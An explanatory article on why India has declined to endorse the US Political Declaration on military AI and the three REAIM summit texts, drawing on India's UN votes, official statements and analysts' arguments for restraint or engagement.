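# India's refusal to endorse the US declaration on military AI and the REAIM Blueprint

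## What India was asked to endorse, and what it did

Between February 2023 and February 2026, the United States and the hosts of three international summits invited governments to endorse four short texts on how armed forces should use artificial intelligence (AI). India has endorsed none of them. One is the US-sponsored Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Political Declaration). The others are the outcome documents of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM): the Call to Action (The Hague, 2023), the Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) and the Pathways to Action (A Coruña, Spain, 2026). India did take part in at least two of the summits, and it co-sponsored the first UN informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026, according to Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for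 evaluation*.

A country endorses one of these texts by adding its name to a public list. It ratifies no treaty and takes on no new legal duty. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, make the same point about the US text, which Steene helped to develop at the Pentagon. A government that dislikes a text does not join, so the evidence of India's refusal is mostly the absence of its name. *Military AI and the urgency of guardrails* (2026), a news summary by Vision IAS for Indian civil-service candidates, describes India as "abstaining" at A Coruña, which means only that India did not add its name.

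REAIM began as an attempt to widen an older set of talks. Since 2016 a Group of Governmental Experts has met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. The group discusses lethal autonomous weapon systems ("autonomous weapons"), which can select and engage targets after activation with little or no human intervention. This is a working description, as states have not agreed on a definition. The group decides by consensus, so one state can block a formal decision. It produced eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019 and only modest results in the next few years, although a clear majority of states wanted a binding instrument, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*.

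The Netherlands and South Korea wanted governments to discuss the rest of military AI as well, according to RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025). Steene and Jenks define military AI broadly enough to include intelligence analysis, decision support for commanders, payroll and promotions. REAIM brings together ministers, companies, academics and campaigners. It is plurilateral, meaning that a self-selected group of states runs it. The CCW, by contrast, is open to every party to the treaty, and the UN General Assembly to every member state.

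| Text | Date | Endorsers | United States | China | Pakistan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | February 2023 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not established | Attended, did not endorse |
| Political Declaration | February 2023, revised November 2023 | 46 in November 2023; 54 by March 2024 | Sponsor | Did not endorse | Not on the November 2023 list | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | 61 | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse; attendance not established |
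| Pathways to Action | February 2026 | 35 at the close; later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Took part, did not endorse |

### The Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023

The Dutch government held the first summit on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 delegates attended, and representatives of 80 states held a closed meeting on the second day. The hosts had not invited Russia, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*.

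REAIM ended with a 25-point Call to Action, most of which requires very little of endorsers. They "recognise", "note" and "see a need". In point 6 they undertake to try to keep people answerable for the decisions they make with the help of AI. In point 8 they acknowledge that a military that adopts AI too slowly may be at a disadvantage, while one that adopts it before enough research and testing may cause inadvertent harm. In point 19 they invite states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles. Just Security judged the Call "relatively unspecific regarding concrete measures", which seems right, because a government could endorse it without changing any of its procurement rules.

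Fifty-seven states endorsed it, including the United States and China. India attended but did not endorse it, and neither did Brazil or South Africa. The *American Journal of International Law* note also lists Israel as a notable absence. Just Security adds Austria, which wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons, so the states that did not endorse it did not necessarily share one view of military AI. The Just Security account does not mention Pakistan.

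Sources differ on how many countries endorsed the Call. WebJosh's repost of a report from *The Hindu* gives "over 60", and Reuters later reported around 60. The figure of 57 is safer because Just Security and the *American Journal of International Law* note both give it, the latter eight months after the summit. The official list is the Dutch government's *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories*. The discrepancy doesn't affect India's status, since the report in *The Hindu* also places it among the countries that did not sign.

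### The Political Declaration, February and November 2023

Bonnie Denise Jenkins, then the US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, launched the American declaration at the same conference. The Call was a joint product of the summit, while the declaration was a US document on which Washington sought comments from other states. Just Security pointed out at the time that neither text refers to the other. The declaration was also more demanding, and its first version listed twelve practices that states should implement. By late October 2023, the State Department had not announced any endorsers.

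A revised text followed in November, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) dates to the 9th. It has ten measures, lettered A to J. Endorsing states agree that they should:

- A. have their military organisations adopt and implement the principles;
- B. take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI within international law, in particular international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), and consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians;
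- C. have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications, weapons included;
- D. take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias;
- E. see to it that the relevant personnel exercise appropriate care;
- F. develop systems with methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that their own defence personnel can understand and audit;
- G. train the people who use or approve these systems to know their limits, and so reduce automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's recommendation too readily;
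- H. give each system an explicit, well-defined use and engineer it for that use;
- I. test systems rigorously within those uses and over their whole life, and monitor any that go on learning after deployment;
- J. build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

Several of these are milder than they sound. Steene and Jenks explain that measure F concerns a state's own defence staff and is not meant to show outsiders the data or design. The bias measure uses the word "minimise" because nobody could meet a standard of eliminating bias. The measures' American origins are also clear. Measure D comes from the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI and closely resembles a NATO principle. Steene and Jenks illustrate measure C with the senior-level reviews that a Pentagon directive already requires for autonomous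 weapons.

Endorsers also commit to implementing the ten measures, making their commitment public, releasing "appropriate information" about implementation and continuing to meet the other endorsers. They promise to promote the measures to the rest of the world, so a state that endorses makes a political, though not legal, commitment to advocate a text of American origin.

In February the State Department proposed that states keep human control over every action critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quoted the clause at the time, and the Associated Press report that TribLive carried lists it among the twelve points. The November text does not mention nuclear weapons. Steene and Jenks comment on each of the ten measures but do not mention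 the clause's removal, and the reason for it remains unclear.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements of the revised declaration on 1 November 2023. Steene and Jenks put the number at 32. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), issued later that month, lists 45 endorsers besides the United States. India, China and Pakistan are not among them. Analysts who spoke to Wang, of the *South China Morning Post*, thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to limit its military options.

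The US declaration had 54 endorsers by the time of their first plenary meeting in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Participants came from 60 countries, so at least six of those countries had not endorsed it. Whether India attended is not documented, and no report lists India among the states that joined after November 2023.

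It is unclear whether the United States still supports the declaration. The March 2024 figure dates from the Biden administration, and there is no clear public record of the Trump administration reaffirming or withdrawing the declaration. That administration's only visible decision on a similar text was not to join the Pathways to Action in February 2026.

### The Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024

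South Korea hosted the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. The Blueprint adopted there (REAIM, 2024) has 20 paragraphs and is more substantial than the Call. Three of those paragraphs are the most relevant to India's position.

In paragraph 5 of the Blueprint, endorsers stress the need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They also call it "especially crucial" to maintain human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear use, in almost the same words that the United States had dropped from its own declaration ten months earlier. The paragraph adds that none of this weakens the long-term aim of abolishing nuclear arms. Of the four texts, only the Blueprint has a nuclear clause in its final version. If India refused to endorse the Blueprint because of nuclear weapons,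 it must have had some other reason for refusing the other three.

Endorsers acknowledge six principles in paragraph 9, including that AI applications should be ethical and human-centric and that militaries must apply AI in accordance with national and international law. Under 9(c), humans remain responsible and accountable for the use and effects of AI, and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. Under 9(e), states need to maintain "appropriate human involvement", including measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force. The word "appropriate" lets each government decide how much involvement is enough. India can hardly object to 9(c), since its ambassador told a UN meeting in June 2026 that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV.

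In paragraph 19 of the Blueprint, endorsers acknowledge the REAIM meetings, REAIM's Global Commission (an expert body that grew out of the first summit), the US Political Declaration, the CCW expert group, the UN Disarmament Commission and the Conference on Disarmament. They describe these processes as complementary and add that the Blueprint does not prejudice discussions elsewhere. A state that endorses the Blueprint therefore recognises the US declaration as one legitimate initiative among several, but does not take on its ten measures. The paragraph does, however, list a plurilateral text of American origin in the same sentence as the UN bodies.

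Under a fourth provision, in paragraph 7, endorsers affirm that militaries must use AI in accordance with international law, including "as applicable" human rights law. *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025), by India's Permanent Mission to the UN, rejects human rights obligations in armed conflict.

*Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports 61 endorsers and more than 90 states at the ministerial roundtable, but does not name them. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a *Korea Herald* report that cites the ministry, names the United States, Japan, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan among the endorsers. China sent a delegation to the ministerial session but chose not to support the text.

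The evidence that India did not endorse the Blueprint in 2024 therefore comes from Indian accounts, with no official list of the 61 endorsers to check them against. Prasad (2024), in *AI in Warfare*, an article for the New Delhi defence think tank CENJOWS, wrote that India had endorsed neither the Blueprint nor the earlier Call and described its approach as "wait and watch". The article also counts China among the Blueprint's endorsers, which is contradicted by the *Korea Herald* and by Lee's Reuters report from Seoul, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. Prasad, an Indian defence researcher, is less likely to have been wrong about India. It is harder to establish whether an Indian delegation attended the Seoul summit, since neither the ministry's statement nor the *Korea Herald* report mentions one.

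### The Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026

Spain hosted the third summit on 4 and 5 February 2026. The Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) has 28 paragraphs and was meant to turn the principles of the first two texts into practice. Endorsers invite states to conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons (paragraph 16) and to keep audit trails and documentation over a system's whole life, including ways of reporting incidents (paragraph 18). Paragraph 21 suggests a national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". Paragraph 23 lists voluntary confidence-building measures. Where consistent with national security, states might share information on their policies and on how they carry out legal reviews, or exchange visits to facilities. They might also consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

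This is more specific than anything in the Call, but it still leaves a great deal to each government. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that delegates also blamed this reluctance on tension between the United States and its European allies.

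The nuclear clause is missing again. Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), find this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That explains reasonably well why those states resist a binding agreement, which REAIM's Global Commission had recommended, but it explains less well why the clause was dropped, since it was non-binding and the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan had all accepted it in Seoul.

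Only 35 of the 85 states present had endorsed when the summit closed. Harjani and Liu counted 40 by 26 February, and the later list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. These figures do not conflict. They are counts of the same list at different dates, as governments joined after the delegates had gone home. Neither the United States nor China is on it, which makes the Pathways the first REAIM document without either. (Waldersee's report has China outside both earlier texts as well, but China did endorse the Call in 2023.)

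Next IAS's *Military AI and the Urgency of Guardrails* says that India took part in the summit but did not sign. The official Spanish list of signatories confirms that India did not sign, though Pakistan did.

Some of these positions are quite settled. Thirty-four states appear on both the State Department's list of November 2023 and the Spanish list. They include Austria, which stayed off the Call in 2023 but later chaired a working group under the Political Declaration. Brazil, South Africa and Israel, the other absentees that commentators noted in The Hague, are on neither list, and nor is India.

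## The Indian government's stated position

India has not explained in its main public statements on military AI why it declined any of the four texts. The fullest of these statements, its 2025 *UNSG Submission* for a report by the UN Secretary-General, mentions neither REAIM nor the Political Declaration. The phrase "wait and watch" comes from Prasad, who does not attribute it to any official. It is unclear whether a minister or diplomat has explained a particular refusal elsewhere, for instance in Parliament. Some reasons in India's general statements could apply to the four texts, but that connection is an inference.

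Some of the official discussion was private. In January 2025, four months after the Seoul summit, the defence and foreign ministries held a three-day seminar on military AI and autonomous weapons at MP-IDSA, a defence think tank in New Delhi. The programme in MP-IDSA's *India's Approach to AI in the Military Domain and Emerging Technologies* (2025) lists the third day as a restricted session.

### The case India makes

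In its submission, India backs "collective global efforts to appropriately regulate" how armed forces develop, deploy and use AI. Most of the submission's eleven short paragraphs concern what kind of regulation India would accept.

India wants rules to cover applications and uses, not the technology or its components. Image-recognition software, for example, can help a weapon find a target or help a doctor read a scan. A rule about targeting affects only the weapon, whereas a restriction on the software or the chips that run it affects both. India therefore asks other states not to stigmatise the technology and says that access for developmental uses "must not be restricted". Such restrictions would first affect countries that buy most of their advanced hardware abroad. Türkiye raised a similar concern in 2023, telling a UN committee that rules on autonomous weapons should not hamper its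 access to civilian research, according to the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023).

In the submission, India also asks regulators to respect "national jurisdiction and competence" and to allow for differences in national capacity. It says discussions should start from "military reality", meaning that armies are already building AI into their doctrines and operations. India accepts that international humanitarian law applies fully to military AI, and regards human judgement and oversight as essential to complying with it. It also says states should use military AI lawfully, in accordance with their right of self-defence.

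Ambassador Charanjeet Singh developed two of these points at the UN exchanges in Geneva on 15 June 2026. Singh warned that new rules must not entrench the technological gap between countries, and called for "equitable access" to AI, NDTV reported. The ambassador also saw a "real risk of fragmentation" as a growing number of plurilateral efforts run alongside the talks on autonomous weapons, with competing sets of rules and less attention for each. Singh said plurilateral efforts should "reinforce and enrich" the established multilateral processes, not replace them.

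This is India's most direct public argument about initiatives like REAIM, and it has considerable merit. The four texts India declined differ in content and endorsers, and summit organisers can choose whom to invite, as the Dutch did when they left out Russia. Egypt made a similar case in November 2023, telling the UN committee that work on military AI guidelines should take place under UN auspices because the UN is the most inclusive platform. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, also describe a "patchwork of existing initiatives" and think the Geneva exchanges could lead to a single forum, though not easily.

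However, the argument that REAIM duplicates UN work is weaker for 2023 than for 2026. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI only in December 2024, after both the Hague and Seoul summits. The CCW expert group deals only with autonomous weapons, so in February 2023 REAIM had little UN work on logistics software or decision support to duplicate. By the A Coruña summit in 2026, the Assembly had taken up the subject and planned its own exchanges.

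India had stated the underlying principle in September 2025, at a Security Council debate that South Korea convened. Speaking for the foreign ministry, George (2025) said in *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'* that states should deliberate and conclude arms control questions "within the appropriate forums", and mentioned the UN Disarmament Commission and the General Assembly. George also accused "a country in our neighbourhood", plainly Pakistan, of sponsoring cross-border terrorism, and added that responsible conduct applies to all of a state's policies. Pakistan had endorsed the Blueprint a year earlier. George did not mention the Blueprint, but the remark suggests that Pakistan's endorsement would do little to persuade India.

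### How India's statements compare with the Blueprint

| Subject | Blueprint | India |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Humans remain responsible and can never transfer responsibility to machines | Accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" |
| Human role | "Appropriate human involvement", including in the use of force | Human judgement and oversight "throughout the AI lifecycle" |
| Humanitarian law | Applies to military AI, which might also improve compliance | The same on both points |
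| Human rights law | Applies "as applicable" | Creates no obligations in armed conflict |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | Humans would take the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Other initiatives | REAIM, the Political Declaration and UN bodies are complementary | Plurilateral efforts should "reinforce and enrich" multilateral ones |

The first three rows show no disagreement that would explain India's refusal. India's wording on human oversight is, if anything, stronger. The positions differ slightly on other initiatives, over the standing that an endorser gives REAIM and the American declaration alongside the UN bodies.

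India's concern about access to technology is harder to connect to its refusal, because the Blueprint deals mainly with how armed forces use AI, the area where India wants rules to apply. Prasad says that the summit expected endorsers to set up "robust control" against misuse, and a government worried about export restrictions might be wary of that phrase. But India shares the concern about misuse. Singh noted in Geneva that nearly every country that contributed to the Secretary-General's report had warned about advanced AI reaching non-state actors.

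India differs more clearly from the Blueprint on human rights law. Its 2025 explanation of vote on military AI objects to including human rights law on the grounds that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that human rights law is outside the remit of the UN's disarmament committee. Only the first objection is relevant at a REAIM summit, and the Blueprint's words "as applicable" would let India endorse the document while maintaining that human rights law does not apply in wartime, although a lawyer might prefer not to rely on that wording.

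The Blueprint also refers to General Assembly resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons, which India had voted against in committee ten months before the Seoul summit. That would have made the Blueprint awkward for India to endorse. The resolution can't have been a reason for India's refusal in The Hague, because it did not yet exist, and it was a much weaker reason by November 2025, when India voted for a later resolution on the same subject.

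The nuclear clause is more serious. In November 2025 India abstained on a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. The UN General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December. According to *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026), the resolution mainly asks states to keep human oversight central to nuclear decisions, publish national policies to that effect and be more open with one another.

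In its 2025 explanation of vote on that resolution, India agreed that AI in nuclear command "raises questions" and that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. It gave three reasons for abstaining: the subject is complex and states do not yet share an understanding of the concepts, AI could improve nuclear command systems, and nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Ballawar, who used to work with the foreign ministry, offers another reason, that the resolution neglects the security concerns of nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as India. India did not mention this in its explanation.

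Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri returned to the subject at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 24 February 2026, as News On AIR's *Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri stresses India's commitment to responsible use* (2026) reported. In India's text of the speech (2026), he repeats that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". The text does not mention the A Coruña summit, held less than three weeks earlier.

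Misri's commitment is consistent with the November abstention because the commitment covers only the decision itself. The Blueprint's clause also covers actions critical to that decision. If an AI system gave a false warning of incoming missiles and a prime minister relied on it to order a launch, a human would have made the decision, as India promises, but people could dispute whether humans had kept control of the critical actions leading up to it. India's view that AI could improve nuclear command gives it a reason to keep the narrower formula. On this evidence, the nuclear clause is India's most plausible objection to the Blueprint's content, although India has not said that it objected to the clause.

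### India's votes and the argument about forum

UN votes test the argument about forum better than speeches do. Every member state has a vote in the First Committee, which considers disarmament resolutions before the full General Assembly does. India's votes in that committee are listed below, except that the entry for resolution 79/239 relies on George's statement that India "supported" it.

| Resolution | Subject | India's vote | Paragraphs it did not support |
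|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | Autonomous weapons | Against | Against three, abstained on seven |
| 79/62 (2024) | Autonomous weapons | Abstained | Against two, abstained on two |
| 79/239 (2024) | Military AI | Supported | Not established |
| 80/57 (2025) | Autonomous weapons | In favour | Abstained on one |
| 80/58 (2025) | Military AI | In favour | Abstained on two |
| 80/23 (2025) | AI in nuclear command | Abstained | None mentioned in its explanation |

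In 2023, the committee approved the draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. India voted against it, along with Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia. India was also the only state to vote against two of the preambular paragraphs, but it abstained on the paragraph that acknowledged the Hague REAIM summit and three other conferences. Iran objected to that paragraph's mention of an event that had deliberately excluded some member states.

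Russia defended its vote against the resolution by arguing that the CCW expert group was the only proper forum for the subject. Many governments that made similar arguments voted for the resolution. The United States called the CCW "uniquely appropriate" and opposed any parallel process. Australia, Japan and South Korea took a similar view, and South Korea said in the same speech that it looked forward to hosting the next REAIM summit. Pakistan wanted the expert group to continue and other UN bodies to play a complementary role. China shared the concern about forum and abstained. South Africa, which has also stayed out of REAIM, abstained only on the paragraph requesting a report from the Secretary-General and supported the rest. Because governments that favored the CCW voted in different ways, a preference for it cannot on its own explain why India voted against the resolution.

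India asks for inclusive forums, but the CCW is less inclusive than the General Assembly. Indonesia supported the 2023 resolution partly because it would bring in countries outside the CCW. Brazil, which had chaired the CCW's expert group for two years, defended the group by pointing out that observer states, the Red Cross and campaign groups take an active part.

India later defended the CCW on other grounds. In its 2024 explanation of vote, it said that the expert group can balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns, and that parallel mandates duplicate effort and resources. It also objected to "contentious concepts" on which states do not agree. India's position on landmines, set out in the same document, may explain its preference for the CCW. India has joined the CCW's protocol on landmines, which it values for taking account of the defence needs of states with long borders,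 but it has not joined the separate convention that bans anti-personnel mines altogether.

Consensus seems to matter to India at least as much as universal membership. When the First Committee considered a group of scientific experts on verifying nuclear disarmament in 2025, India supported the idea but wanted the group to answer to the Conference on Disarmament and to work by consensus. It called separate votes on several paragraphs to make the point. Because the case did not involve AI, it is useful evidence that India's concern about forum is habitual and not specific to REAIM. India also benefits from its preferred forums because it can block any decision there.

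By November 2025, two years of objections had produced a version of the annual resolution on autonomous weapons that India supported, though it still abstained on one paragraph because of human rights law. In its 2025 explanation of vote, India thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns but repeated that the CCW is the appropriate forum.

This position also explains why India declined the four texts even though they are voluntary and India has itself called for a non-binding political declaration on autonomous weapons. MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates* describes India as a champion of "flexible, voluntary commitments". But India wants the CCW expert group to agree any declaration on autonomous weapons, so that India would help to write it and could block wording it disliked. It could do neither with the finished American text it was invited to endorse. Misri took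 a similar line on outer space in February 2026, saying that India was open to non-binding measures if they were universal and non-discriminatory and did not take the place of a treaty.

India does not apply this rule to every subject, so its objection cannot be to summit declarations in general. Misri told the same meeting that 89 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, the outcome of an AI summit that India had hosted the week before. He called it "a broad-based global consensus". India could fairly answer that the declaration is about economic growth and social good, and that George's principle covers only arms control.

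The CCW expert group, the forum India prefers, adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and its chair later presented the report to the body preparing the CCW's review conference, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it should be binding, the approach India had endorsed in its 2025 explanation. The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* that Lex International, which funds campaign work on such issues, nevertheless counted India among the "key opponents" of treaty negotiations, along with the United States, Russia and Israel.

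The review conference in November then failed to open negotiations. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. The New Indian Express' headline, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), was more hopeful than ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It is unclear whether India backed Russia's objection, but the episode illustrates a drawback of consensus that anyone who accepts India's argument about forum must also accept.

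On military AI more broadly, India's votes fit its argument much better. It supported the General Assembly's resolutions in both 2024 and 2025, and the second led to the Geneva exchanges of 15 to 17 June 2026. The UN disarmament office convened these with the Netherlands and South Korea, and India was a co-sponsor. India will evidently work with REAIM's founders on military AI at a UN meeting. The United States did not attend (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The participants did not agree on any measures, though most wanted further consultations. South Korea's ambassador proposed that governments spend the following months considering what the General Assembly might do next.

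Another practical advantage of UN procedure is that India can support a resolution without supporting every paragraph. India voted for resolution 80/58 as a whole but abstained on two paragraphs, and then put its objection to human rights obligations on record. States cannot vote on individual paragraphs of a REAIM text. If India endorsed one, it could publish its reservations separately, but the list of endorsers would show only its name.

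## Why analysts think India stayed out, and whether it should have

India has not officially explained its individual refusals, so analysts have inferred its reasons from its arms-control record and its rivalries. They mostly agree on why India is cautious but disagree on whether the caution is wise. Much of their writing is about autonomous weapons rather than the four texts that India declined.

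### The case for restraint

MP-IDSA, the defence ministry's think tank, makes the fullest version of this case in its brief on autonomous weapons. India has long refused agreements that bind states unequally, above all the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and requires all other members not to have nuclear weapons. China qualifies because it first tested in 1964, but India first tested in 1974 and could join only by disarming. MP-IDSA sees the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty as similarly unequal. It also cites India's refusal to join the landmine convention, which it attributes to the border with Pakistan.

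India did join the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. MP-IDSA suggests this may be because both impose universal and verified bans, but the biological convention has no verification system. Equal treatment is a better explanation, since neither convention lets some members keep the weapons it bans.

The same reasoning applies fairly easily to AI. China is automating its forces and Pakistan has nuclear weapons, and MP-IDSA concludes that India cannot accept a legal framework that favours countries with more advanced technology. The Statesman's *AI Warfare* adds cross-border terrorism as a reason. Rules on new weapons also tend to suit the countries that already have them. The Political Declaration's measure on senior oversight resembles a review that the Pentagon already required, so the United States could accept it with little change to its own practice. A country still working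 out how to buy and test military AI systems would be copying American practice.

A Reuters report from A Coruña, carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, described governments as facing a "prisoner's dilemma". They might all be safer if everyone accepted limits, but each fears accepting limits that its rivals ignore, and India's most important rival is China.

This is a strong argument against a treaty on autonomous weapons, the subject of the MP-IDSA brief. Extending it to REAIM is an inference, and parts of the brief weigh against that inference. The brief describes the Political Declaration without hostility, as a soft-law approach that leaves countries free to develop and deploy the technology. It also recommends that India encourage confidence-building measures, which the Pathways contain. It opposes work on autonomous weapons outside the CCW.

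### The case for joining early

C. Raja Mohan, an Indian foreign-policy analyst, drew the opposite lesson from the nuclear history in an *Indian Express* article written just before the Seoul summit. DRDO (2024), the defence ministry's research and development organisation, reprinted it in its press digest. Raja Mohan wrote that indecision and ideological hesitation over nuclear arms control had "cost the nation dearly", and that it is easier to shape rules while others are still designing them than to change them later. The 1967 cut-off date is an example, because a country disadvantaged by such a date has very little chance of changing it once it is in a treaty.

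The article described India as in "watch-and-wait" mode, studying the new initiatives while holding back from full involvement. A month later, Prasad called India's approach "wait and watch" and urged the country to become a rule-setter. Prasad cites the article, so the two descriptions are probably not independent. Both also describe India before the Seoul summit. India has since declined two more texts, which makes "waiting" a less convincing description.

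A February 2026 article in *The Hindu* also urged engagement, according to two summaries written for exam candidates, one by Vision IAS and the other SuperKalam's *Military AI and urgency of guardrails*. The article called the moral arguments for banning autonomous weapons weak but recommended that India promote its own non-binding framework, under which states would keep AI out of nuclear decisions, share data on AI development voluntarily and agree on which military uses are riskiest. India had just declined a document that included voluntary confidence-building measures, so the proposal makes most sense if India's objection is to who wrote the document.

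Others have made the case in more general terms. Carnegie India's *Charting the Global Dialogue on Military AI* (2024), an event summary, lists the Political Declaration and REAIM as examples of needed discussions, along with a dialogue that includes developing countries' views. MP-IDSA published the case for restraint, but Sujan Chinoy, whom it listed as its head in January 2025, spoke of the need for urgent global norms at a defence forum in Beijing in September 2026, as Deccan Chronicle's *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026) reported.

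Raja Mohan (2024) urged India to shape the process but did not quite ask it to endorse the result. India could attend every summit and propose wording without endorsing the final text. In *The Bhabha Blueprint*, Raja Mohan (2026) again urged India to help shape norms, this time for AI in general, while building up its own capabilities.

### What endorsing would require

Legal review of weapons is a useful test because both the Political Declaration and the Pathways include it. Suppose the Indian Army wants to buy a drone that recognises and attacks armoured vehicles. Military lawyers would ask whether any treaty bans it, and whether soldiers could use it in the expected conditions while still distinguishing military targets from civilians. To answer the second question, they would need test results, such as how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank at dusk and whether an operator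 has time to call off the attack. They might approve the drone for open desert but not for towns. If a software update changed how the drone recognised targets, they would need new test results.

The review would take time, which would matter most in an emergency purchase. But no outsider would see the review or be able to overturn it. India already accepts that humanitarian law applies fully to military AI, and it could hardly comply with that law without asking questions like these.

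India has no treaty duty to carry out such reviews. The duty comes from Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which neither India nor the United States has ratified. But the CCW's eleven guiding principles of 2019 also call for legal reviews, by MP-IDSA's own summary, and MP-IDSA wants India to base a political declaration on them, so the reviews themselves can't be much of an obstacle.

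The Political Declaration's promise to release "appropriate information" about implementation is a bigger commitment. Journalists or Pakistani diplomats could quote that promise if an Indian drone killed civilians, and ask whether anyone had reviewed the weapon. India could refuse to answer, but that would be more embarrassing than if it had never endorsed anything. Even so, critics would struggle to prove a breach. The USI of India, a military think tank in New Delhi, points out that governance of military AI rests mostly on voluntary principles, with little detail on how to implement them or check compliance.

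A voluntary text could later become law if governments reuse its wording in a treaty, or follow it so consistently, and with such a sense of obligation, that it becomes customary law. Some supporters of voluntary rules hope for something like this. The article in *The Hindu*, as summarized by Vision IAS, concludes that norms may lead to a legally binding framework. The A Coruña summit aimed for "effective and tangible measures", according to Just Security's *Artificial Urgency*. An official in New Delhi could reasonably see the Call, the Blueprint and the Pathways as successive steps toward binding rules.

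So far, though, governments have been reluctant to accept stronger commitments. Fewer endorsed the Pathways than endorsed either earlier REAIM text. Harjani and Liu of RSIS found that the Pathways left out three of the five core recommendations of REAIM's own Global Commission. The CCW has still not opened treaty negotiations after a decade of expert talks.

Staying out also does little to protect India from customary law. To exempt itself from an emerging custom, a state has to object openly and persistently, and India has only declined to endorse the texts. They could still become binding law, but on the record so far that risk is a poor reason to refuse them.

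### Whether staying out costs India influence

Raja Mohan's argument depends on absent states losing influence, but India has not been absent at the UN. It chaired the CCW expert group in 2017–18 and co-sponsored the Geneva exchanges in 2026. According to Webindia123's *UN frameworks vital for equal voice on military AI rules* (2026), Deepayan Basu Ray, who directs the UN's disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific, said on 4 December 2026 that the UN framework is essential to giving all member states an equal voice on military AI. A UN official would be expected to say this, but member states do have an equal voice when they vote.

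This is less true of first drafts. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), a report by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, says that Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands consulted partners including France and Kenya before the A Coruña summit. Kenya, which also co-hosted the Seoul summit, has far smaller armed forces than India but has twice had a role in organising. The Netherlands and South Korea, which helped convene the Geneva exchanges, can then bring ideas from REAIM to the UN, where India has to contest them paragraph by paragraph.

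But Kenya's advantage came from helping to organise the meetings, not from endorsing their outcomes. Endorsement does seem to give states some opportunities, as it did for Austria in the Political Declaration's working groups. India has probably lost some influence over REAIM's texts and very little at the UN, though nobody has measured either.

### Whether American sponsorship is the obstacle

*AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, says it is hard to separate statements like the Political Declaration from Washington's competition with China. India, which prizes its freedom to deal with all sides, might have stayed out for that reason.

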